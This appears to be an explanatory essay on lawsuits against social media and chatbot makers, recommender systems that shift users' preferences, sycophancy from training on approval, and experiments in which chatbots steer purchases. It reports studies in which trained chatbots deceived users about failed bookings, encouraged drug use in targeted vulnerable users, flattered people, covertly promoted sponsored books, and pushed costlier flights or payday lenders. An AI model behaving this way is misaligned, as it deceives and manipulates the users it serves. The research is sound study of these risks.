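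New Mexico won a larger case against Meta. A jury found thousands of violations and set a $375 million penalty, and in August the judge added $567 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) for users under 18. Meta has said it will appeal.

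Later that month Meta settled with 47 states and other American jurisdictions for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. A former engineering director, Arturo Béjar, had testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed them. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the maximum payment is about a month's revenue. The product changes may matter more. According to Shahid, users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can alter, no access between midnight and six, and the option of a non-personalised feed. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some critics doubt such terms would have survived a constitutional challenge if a law or a court had imposed them.

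About $5 billion of the total depends on whether the states persuade Meta's competitors to accept similar terms. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a bounty and has found no precedent for it. The commercial reason is that a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead. The tobacco settlement contained a milder version, which allowed lower payments to states that didn't enforce laws imposing similar costs on cigarette makers outside the deal. TikTok has since reached its own agreement with Alabama, which will receive $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle.

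Most individual cases now end without a verdict. In the autumn of 2026, TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap settled with two teenagers whose cases were meant to guide thousands of others. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win. Although it is hard to prove that a particular feature harmed a particular person, he thinks it is hard for the companies to make that argument to a jury. Settlements create no legal precedent and leave less public evidence about what the products do.

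The chatbot cases are at an earlier stage. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with most of her suit against Character.AI, a maker of AI companions, including claims that the product's design was defective. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in early 2026. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, and Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another accusing the company of putting engagement before safety. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

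### Where AI products differ

Slot machines put nothing into the body, yet American psychiatrists have classed gambling disorder with the addictions since 2013. Chatbots could therefore cause dependence too, though not in the way nicotine does. But cigarettes are dangerous even to a smoker who is happy to smoke, whereas the harm from a chatbot depends much more on what it replaces and what it says, such as whether it teaches users algebra or flatters them.

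AI products are also far more useful than cigarettes. A tax on every hour with a chatbot would discourage a student from checking her homework as much as it would discourage a lonely man from talking to an AI companion until four in the morning. The British sugar tax is a better model than the cigarette tax, since it gave companies a reason to remove one ingredient and left people free to drink as much as before. A regulator could try the same with a particular feature, such as messages that plead with a user not to leave.

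Shahid thinks the comparison with cigarettes fails because a platform collects data about its users and keeps changing. A packet of cigarettes is the same for everyone who buys it, and a casino has to choose a machine that will keep many different players gambling. An AI companion could learn that one man stays longer when it asks about his late wife and another when it makes jokes. Critics would struggle to define the product, and a court would have to work out what one person's version had done to him. The company could more easily find out what a version does by giving a random group of users a different one and comparing the results.

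An app developer can also test several versions in a day, while a food company may need months to test and sell a new recipe. A settlement that lists autoplay and notifications might therefore cover the features that mattered in 2026 but miss their replacements. A limit on total time is harder to evade, though it also cuts off useful time.

How much a company gains from heavy use depends largely on how it charges. A company that charges a flat monthly fee for a chatbot earns nothing extra from a subscriber who talks to it all night, and has to pay for the computing he uses. The company still wants him to renew, but it would gain more from a hundred subscribers who each use the chatbot for ten minutes a day. If the company sells advertising or charges by the message instead, the heavy user becomes its best customer.

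## How a system trained on people's choices can change the people

Food companies and casinos tried changes to their products and kept the ones that brought customers back. A recommender system, which selects what to show each user, makes such adjustments automatically and continually. So does a chatbot whose developer trains it on users' ratings. In both cases, training raises a score that depends on how people respond. The score can go up because the system suits people better, or because people have changed in ways that make them easier to suit.

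### How the training works

Suppose a video app shows a cookery video to 1,000 people and 80 of them click on it. The app's recommender is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers that predicts how likely a person is to click on a video, based on what the app knows about both. Training adjusts the numbers so that the predictions better match what people did. The app then shows each person the videos with the highest predictions, records the new clicks and trains the formula again. Purchases, ratings or minutes watched can replace clicks.

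By the second round of training, the records come from people who have already used the feed. If a month of cookery videos has made a man keener on cooking, he clicks more and the predictions for him improve. The score would improve in the same way if he had always liked cooking and the app had only just detected it. Training keeps whatever raises the score, so the system can change him without anyone at the company intending it.

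Chatbots learn in a similar way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains a model to imitate good answers. The model then answers many prompts, and the company scores the answers using various reward signals and trains the model to produce more of the kinds that score well. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. Since people can't rate every answer, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

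### One response or a hundred days

A myopic system chooses whatever will score best now. A developer can instead train a system to maximise the total score over a long series of responses, so that a low score now is worth accepting if it leads to higher scores later. The number of responses that count towards the total is called the horizon.

Suppose a viewer currently likes football, and a system scores 5 a day by showing it to her. If the system shows her celebrity gossip instead, it scores only 3 a day for the first ten days, but by then she has acquired a taste for gossip, and the system scores 8 a day after that.

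| Horizon | Total from football | Total from gossip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 50 | 30 |
| 16 days | 80 | 78 |
| 17 days | 85 | 86 |
| 100 days | 500 | 750 |

Changing her taste gives the higher total if the system plans more than about 17 days ahead. The total of 750 values each day by her taste on that day. If gossip is still worth only 3 a day by her original taste, the total by that taste is 300, compared with 500 for football. If the system gives each day less than about 91 per cent of the weight of the day before, changing her taste never gives the higher total, however far ahead the system plans.

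Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this result for a simple case where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than any available without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal strategy changes the person. The theorem is about optimal strategies, which a real system might never find. For example, ten days of poor scores could end the gossip experiment before scores improved.

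A system with a short horizon can also do harm. A misleading headline may win a click today and leave the reader trusting the feed less tomorrow. A short-horizon system would keep using such headlines, while one with a longer horizon could learn to avoid them. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of harmful influence while rewarding the system for another.

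### Simulated feeds

Research on this problem began with simulations. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a system can learn to sacrifice present rewards for later ones even if its developers train it only on present ones. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future data, for example by changing its users. The incentives to cause such a shift are called hidden because ordinary training doesn't pick them up.

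In one test, a program played a game in which defecting raised its score by half a point in the current round but lowered it by a point in the next. Programs that learned only from the current round's reward almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then trained many programs at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these programs learned to cooperate, even though each was still trained only on the current round's reward. Those that happened to cooperate did better over several rounds, so they were more likely to be copied. A company that trains its feed on clicks but keeps whichever version retains the most users after a month selects in a similar way.

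Krueger and his co-authors then built a toy news feed in which seeing an article always made simulated readers more interested in its topic. With selection, the predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests also changed faster and further. Because the researchers built these readers to be impressionable, the result doesn't show how impressionable real readers are. Rotating the programs among different groups of users, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple games but not in the news feed.

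Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure induced preference shifts, the changes in people's preferences that a recommender causes. In their simulation, users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The researchers compared a feed optimized for the short term, one optimized for the long term, and one optimized for the long term with a penalty for shifting tastes. They scored users' choices by their tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

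| Tastes used for scoring | Myopic | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon feed did best on the measure a company would normally use and worst on the other two. It moved nearly everyone towards the same tastes, as the myopic feed did to a lesser degree. The penalty prevented most of the harm but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss that a company with competitors might be reluctant to accept. Carroll and colleagues also showed that a model could learn from past choices how users' tastes would change under a new feed, so a company could in principle check a feed before releasing it. They chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens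 in practice.

Newer simulations use language models instead of simulated users that follow hand-written rules. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 AI agents browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films and came to rate those genres more highly, especially after 20 pages. This may only mean that the agents had learned from human writing how people are supposed to react.

### Chatbots trained on approval

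Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained real language models, though with simulated users. They started with a small model its developer had already trained to behave safely, and rewarded it for positive feedback. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreeing with extreme political opinions. When a ticket-booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded.

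In another version, only 2 per cent of the simulated users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity detected few problems. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling.

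Most of this behaviour exploits users without changing what they want. The false booking deceives the user about a fact, and the drug user already wanted encouragement. The case closest to preference shaping involved simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience and they rated the chatbot's later replies more highly, so the chatbot learned to play down the risks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence against the horizon argument.

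A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal's influence. The model had seemed slightly off to some expert testers, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

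*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery as they do of misleading headlines, but if they come to depend on it, training for long-term satisfaction may reward it even more.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training on approval can magnify a small bias. In its model, training multiplies the odds of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false claim 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point higher than every correction. At a training strength of 1, the odds of agreement rise from 1 to 4 to about 2.7 to 4, so the chatbot agrees 40 per cent of the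 time. At a strength of 2, it agrees 65 per cent of the time. If corrections score higher instead, the same training makes the chatbot more truthful.

To see which happens in practice, Shapira and his co-authors had publicly available reward models score answers to questions in which the user had suggested something false. Some answers agreed with the user and others corrected the mistake. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the rest. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim, but this requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and they did not test their version of the penalty.

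Human approval may not be the main source of the problem, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three sets of human comparisons between chatbot answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The two answers were most often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. So remembering a user can make a chatbot more sycophantic without further training.

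*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds that the usual tests for sycophancy can mislead. They count how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees, which depends on both how far the user's opinion pulls the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Training after the first stage mostly changes how firmly the model holds its answer.

All these studies measure changes in the chatbot. They don't show that a person who spends a year with a flattering chatbot comes to want more flattery or grows less willing to hear criticism. The four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to testing this. People in that trial became more inclined to seek AI companionship.

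### What happens to real users

Several large experiments found little change in users' opinions. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. Over three months these people spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced what Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on attitudes. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) had nearly 9,000 people use an imitation of YouTube with balanced or slanted recommendations, and the slant had only limited effects on their policy views.

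These results count against the idea that feeds easily remake people. But political opinions may be firmer than a taste for gossip or expensive coffee, and removing an algorithm may not undo ten years of its effects. A seven-week experiment on X by Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) supports the second point. Switching the ranking algorithm on moved some of users' political opinions to the right, while switching it off had no comparable effect. People had begun following new accounts while the algorithm was on and kept following them after it was switched off.

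Evidence about tastes is scarcer. In an experiment at Spotify, David Holtz and colleagues (2020) found that personalised podcast recommendations increased listening by about 29 per cent and made each person's choices about 12 per cent less varied. The recommendations also affected what people played from other parts of the app. Bowles would look for this kind of carry-over as a sign that preferences had changed, but it might only mean that people had found podcasts they would have liked anyway.

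Short experiments may also miss slow effects. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experience, describes a YouTube test that made recommendations more varied. More people became daily viewers, and the effect was still growing after four months. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Neither result shows that tastes changed, since people may have learned what to expect from the service.

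A change in the recommender can also cause a lasting change in people's behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign and rearranged their feeds, and people remained more engaged after the campaign ended. Researchers could mistake this for a change in taste unless they gave the treatment and control groups the same feed afterwards.

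### Constructive Alignment

If a system can influence the preferences it serves, its developers have to decide how much influence to allow. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for such a system and found that each either risked influence people might not want or made the system too cautious to be useful. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that influence is unavoidable and try to set limits on it. They argue that people have preferences at several levels, from passing urges to lasting values, that these change over time, and that interaction with technology helps to form them. Their model therefore tracks a person's preferences and beliefs as things that the AI's actions and the design of the product can alter. The system tries to improve the person's well-being within five limits:

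- Inner coherence: it should not create too much conflict between a person's urges, goals and values.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should not look back on the whole period with serious regret.
- Bounded influence: it should not move preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate.
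- Empowerment under uncertainty: when it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

The viewer who came to prefer gossip shows why one limit would not be enough. On day 100 she may be glad of the change because she is judging it by her new taste, so reflective endorsement would allow it. If the gossip was accurate, epistemic integrity would allow it too. Bounded influence could rule it out, but it could also rule out changes that most people would welcome. The formula adds up each day's distance from the baseline, so a shift of 2 points that lasts 100 days counts as much as a shift of 20 points that lasts ten. Someone who came to love opera only because of a music app would eventually exceed any fixed limit.

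A different baseline could avoid this result. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, who would also change what a student wants. They concede that comparing with no intervention works badly for someone whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave open how to choose the baseline, where to set the limits and how to measure preferences, and they report no experiments. Measurement may be the hardest problem, because the system would have to infer a person's preferences from the same clicks, ratings and conversations that it influences.

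## How far AI conversation moves what people buy

Researchers can see whether a chatbot has changed what a person picks, but they can't easily tell whether it has changed what she wants. In an experimental online bookshop, chatbots that promoted certain titles got about three in five people to choose one, nearly three times as many as an ordinary search page did. Most of these people cared little about the choice and would rather have had a dollar than the book they chose. There is less evidence from real shopping, and it shows smaller effects. ChatGPT has begun to carry advertisements, which its developer promises to keep out of the answers.

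### The bookshop experiments

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American ebook readers in early 2026 to choose one book from 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. The readers expected to receive the book after the study. Of the books each reader saw, software marked a random fifth as sponsored, so sponsored books were neither better than the rest nor better suited to the reader. Someone choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

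The first experiment compared three versions of the shop. One was a search page with sponsored books at the top of the results. In another, a chatbot showed a row of books with the sponsored one first and described them neutrally. The third looked the same, but the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. A second experiment added two variations on the persuasive chatbot. In one, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". In the other, they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

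Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether the shop had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. The detection score below is the average of these scores.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
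| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made a difference of only 4.4 points, which could be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by another 34 points. If persuasion put nobody off those books, it won over nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else. Results did not differ significantly between the five models tested, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

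The rate was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be chance. Each group had roughly 400 people, and the labelled version ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one. Labels may help a little, but more than half of the people who had a warning still took a sponsored book.

Most people did not notice the persuasion. Only 22 per cent of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, as did 15 per cent of those who used the one that hid its purpose. Those who did notice were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

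The chatbots chose their own tactics. On average they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they were much more likely to connect it with the reader's tastes. They also added warnings and reservations about the other books, or described them in a flat sentence that gave no reason to read them. Outright lies were rare. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives. Salvi and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the tactic caused the choice, because the chatbot may have used it more on people who were already easier to persuade.

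Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for a quiet novel about grief. The chatbot warmly describes a sponsored book and says that another book, which she would have loved, "may feel slow". She still wants the same kind of novel, but she picks the sponsored one. The chatbot has steered her at her expense by giving her a worse opinion of the alternative.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing, each person could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, depending on the version of the shop, and none of the differences was significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people talked into a book they didn't want should have readily taken the money.

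The result could also be explained by the books being so similar that the chatbot changed many choices while doing each person little harm. Suppose a man values the sponsored book at 80 cents and the one he would otherwise have picked at 90 cents. He takes the dollar over either book, so the test can't detect his 10-cent loss. A woman who values the two books at $1.20 and $1.30 keeps whichever one she has, so her loss also goes undetected. The test would detect steering that left many people with much worse books, and it found no sign of that.

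The test also counts against the idea that the chatbots made people want books more. The researchers had predicted that people who chose a book with a chatbot would be more likely to keep it, but they weren't. People enjoyed the chatbots more than the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it.

The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose between the book and the dollar again. The share keeping the book hardly changed among people who had used the search page. It fell by 3.2 percentage points among those who had used the neutral chatbot and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of the people in those groups who had kept their book. Some of those who switched to the dollar may have been objecting to the manipulation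 rather than the book. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, perhaps because a label shows that someone paid to promote the book but not that the chatbot's advice is part of the promotion.

The experiments show that a chatbot can strongly steer choices between similar products that most participants valued at less than a dollar. They don't show that it can create a new want, because every participant already read ebooks regularly and had to choose one. Nobody spent their own money, so the results don't measure any effect on total spending. The task took about 11 minutes, too short to reveal a lasting change in taste.

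Each person also dealt with a single chatbot, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere or use other AI tools. Hayek's argument that no producer can determine what people want relied on rival sellers and the example of other people, and this design excluded both. If three bookshops' chatbots had each argued for a different novel, they might have cancelled each other out, or the reader might have ended up with all three books. A real advertiser, though, would match books to readers instead of choosing them at random, which could make persuasion more effective.

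### Experiments with real customers and dearer products

The best evidence on real spending comes from a large online retailer that sells across more than 100 countries. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analysed seven randomised experiments the company ran in 2023 and 2024. One involved about 44,600 customers who had asked a question before buying. Two thirds got an AI chatbot, and the rest got the company's usual automatic message that no help was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3 per cent.

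More people bought something, but buyers did not spend noticeably more per order. They also did not return goods more often or give lower ratings, which suggests that the chatbot wasn't leading people to buy things they regretted. Across the experiments, newer and less active customers responded most. AI improvements to the site's search and product descriptions typically raised sales by 2 to 3 per cent. At least one use of AI in advertising had no detectable effect.

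Much of the chatbot's effect could come from simply giving customers information. A customer who asks whether a coat comes in a larger size and gets no answer may well not buy it. The chatbot was compared with an automatic message, and any competent shop assistant might have done as well in that comparison. Fang and colleagues had no access to the conversations and say they can't separate information from persuasion. They also can't tell whether customers would otherwise have spent the extra money at another shop, which matters for Galbraith's claim that sellers make people want more overall. One of the researchers worked for the retailer and two had been its consultants.

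The two experiments measured different things, so the 16 per cent gain can't be compared directly with the near tripling. In the bookshop, the chatbot only had to influence which book a person took. Customers in the retailer's experiment were free to keep their money, and about 93 per cent of them bought nothing.

The bookshop experiments also don't show whether a chatbot would recommend something plainly worse for the customer. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by telling 23 models that they worked for a travel site with sponsors and asking them for a flight to Mumbai. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as a similar one. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on twelve models. The ten whose weights anyone can download recommended the more expensive flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, with individual models ranging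 from 17 to 81 per cent.

In the same study, the average for the ten models fell to 1.0 per cent when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. This simple defence helps people who think to ask, but in the bookshop most people never suspected that they needed to. The table is also little use when the product itself is a bad idea. The researchers instructed the ten models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and had a user describe money troubles to them. The models mentioned such lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies.

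No shoppers took part in these tests, and a real traveller might notice that she was paying an extra $700. The two OpenAI models in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were also old. But the tests show that many models will follow a commercial instruction even when it is obviously against the user's interest, so a lot depends on the instructions companies give them.

### What shoppers do with the advice

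Broderick reported that shoppers reject about six in ten AI suggestions, but shoppers can reject that many and still be heavily steered. A reader in the bookshop who saw five books and took the sponsored one had rejected four of the chatbot's five suggestions. The rejection rate would be better evidence of independence if shoppers rejected products more often when the assistant had a reason to push them.

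Checking other sources is a stronger protection. When an AI recommends a brand they don't know, 98 per cent of consumers look for confirmation elsewhere, according to a survey described in RetailWire's *Will Shoppers Ever Stop Second-Guessing AI Brand Recommendations?* (2026). In another survey, of 2,000 British and American consumers, 69 per cent of those who had received irrelevant suggestions stopped using the assistant and searched elsewhere (Tarre, *Shoppers embrace AI assistants but ditch poor advice*, 2026). But persuasive suggestions are often relevant, which gives shoppers less reason to reject them. Some shoppers in a further survey regretted following an AI's advice (Walk-Morris, *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations*, 2026).

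Few people want AI to decide what they buy. The research company Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 Americans and found that 31 per cent would let AI narrow their choices of household supplies and 28 per cent their choices of electronics. Narrowing the choices can still largely determine what someone buys, as it did for the man who bought the top brand of batteries because he never saw the cheaper one.

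Assistants also talk people out of buying. A February 2026 survey of 1,035 American adults found that 63.1 per cent had used AI to research products, up from 49 per cent a year earlier. Of those who shopped with AI, 50.9 per cent had dropped a purchase after an assistant raised concerns, according to EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see*. Galbraith's advertisers had no equivalent, since their commercials didn't give people reasons to keep what they already owned. An honest warning can save someone from a bad purchase. But raising reservations about rival products was also among the tactics the bookshop chatbots used most, and a shopper can't easily tell an honest warning from a sales tactic.

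Surveys like these rely on memory, and firms that sell marketing services carried out or paid for several of them. Records of real conversations don't rely on memory, but they have gaps too. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, searched 317 stored conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found 67 in which someone wanted help with a purchase, mostly of travel or lodging. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. The person wrote again about the same purchase in only 18. One person rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away. Nobody said they had bought anything, decided to buy, or given up on buying.

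The advice may still have affected what people bought, since they rarely return to tell a chatbot about a purchase. The sample is small, an AI classified the conversations with no independent human check, and Tannenbaum works for a company that helps brands appear in AI answers. Still, the study shows why conversation records alone aren't enough to measure how often chatbots persuade people. A company would at least have to link the records to purchases.

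Tannenbaum also shows why a survey figure can mislead. In a July 2026 survey of American adults, 57.5 per cent of AI users said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it, and the same share said a chatbot had put them off a purchase. If each shopping conversation has the same independent chance q of leading to a purchase, the chance of at least one purchase in m conversations is 1 − (1 − q)^m. After 20 conversations, that chance is about 57 per cent even if only one conversation in 24 leads to a purchase. After two conversations, it is that high only if more than one in three leads to a purchase. Without knowing how many conversations people had, we can't tell from the survey whether chatbots have a weak or strong influence on what people buy.

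### Advertising in chatbots today

Google began showing advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, before OpenAI put them in ChatGPT. According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended them to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. OpenAI started showing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had expanded to Britain, Japan, Brazil and several other countries, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and at the end of that month it let advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa buy space directly. Its rival Anthropic mocked the introduction of ads in ChatGPT in its first Super Bowl campaign, according to 杨's Chinese news report *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (2026).

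ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and most of them are on the two plans that can carry advertisements, the free plan and a cheap one called Go. OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to people on more expensive plans or to users it identifies as under 18. Free users can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages and give up some features, such as making images.

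According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, a labelled advertisement may appear below an answer. A system separate from the chatbot chooses the advertisement based on the current conversation, the advertisement's apparent relevance and the advertiser's bid. If the user has left personalisation on, the system can also use her past chats and the information about her in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI promises that advertisers can't influence the answers or read the conversations, and that it doesn't place advertisements near topics such as health or politics. It also says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

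If OpenAI keeps these promises, the 61.2 per cent from the bookshop is a poor guide to the effect of its advertisements. They are more like the sponsored books that the neutral chatbot listed first. Listing those books first had little effect, and the advertisements are more separate from the advice than the books were. The system can still time an advertisement well, but that may only serve a want the user already has, as with the prams advertised to a man searching for cots.

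Users can also message some advertisers through an advertisement to ask questions before they buy. The advertiser sees only those messages, but OpenAI's promise of independence covers ChatGPT's answers, not the advertiser's replies. The advertiser could therefore use the kind of persuasion that worked in the bookshop, though the user would at least know that she was talking to a seller.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The increase may only be seasonal, and $3 billion is small next to the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026. Growth also doesn't prove that the ads work. Many television campaigns lose money,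 and in late August advertising agencies were complaining that they saw no results from ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

If advertisements kept separate from answers sell little, companies could come under pressure to mix the two. In the bookshop, a chatbot that argued for the sponsored books sold 2.3 times as many of them as one that only showed them first. A company that charged advertisers for each sale would therefore have a strong reason to let its chatbot argue for their products. Users who discovered this might leave, and OpenAI says that its advertisements have so far had no effect on its measures of trust. But most people in the bookshop noticed nothing, so the risk of losing users may be a weak deterrent. Outsiders can test for bias by asking a chatbot the same question many times and checking whether it favours advertisers, but they would need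 to see the company's instructions and records to find out why it does.

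## Shopping agents and whose preferences they act on

A shopper who takes a chatbot's advice still decides what to buy, but some AI systems now make that decision too. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes an assistant, which gives the user a shortlist, from an agent, which selects a single product. An agent may also pay for the product. Amazon's Rufus answers questions and suggests alternatives, while Meta's Muse can research a product and buy it once the user approves. The user can refuse, but may be judging one product without having seen the ones the agent rejected.

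### One order and five sets of preferences

Suppose a woman tells an agent to buy her some running shoes for under $100. The pair that arrives could reflect any of these:

- Her stated wish: this rules out expensive shoes but leaves hundreds of pairs. She didn't mention that she runs on muddy paths, or that she would happily pay $105 for a pair that lasted twice as long.
- Her past behaviour: she has twice bought a wide fitting, so the agent looks for one. But she also buys shoes for her son, and the agent may mistake his taste for hers.
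- The model's own biases: when several pairs look equally good, the model may tend to pick whichever is at the top of the page.
- The platform's interest: the shop earns more from its own brand, so it gives that brand a badge or tells its agent to favour it.
- The seller's optimisation: a shoe company tries out descriptions on AI models and finds that "recommended by running coaches" wins more orders.

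The shoes cost $94, fit, and satisfy her instruction, so she has no obvious complaint. She can't tell whether her own tastes or the company's wording determined the choice. If the wording did, the company steered the purchase without shaping her preferences. Unlike the bookshop chatbots, which had to persuade readers, the company didn't have to persuade her.

When an agent chooses a product for a shopper, the purchase is poor evidence of what she wants. The seller's wording may have influenced the agent's choice. If the order goes into her shopping history, a later agent may treat that choice as her own preference.

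A platform can also influence an order through the questions its agent asks. An agent that asks a shopper about cushioning but never about durability won't learn of any reason to reject a soft shoe that wears out quickly. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this kind of influence, though only with simulated shoppers. Human advisers can have divided loyalties too, which is why the law imposes duties of loyalty on some of them.

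### What agents choose in experiments

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) to measure what affects an agent's choice. Each page showed eight products of one type, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. For each of eight product types, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. They asked the agent to buy something that would suit a typical person, so the experiment shows how models choose when the shopper hasn't stated specific preferences.

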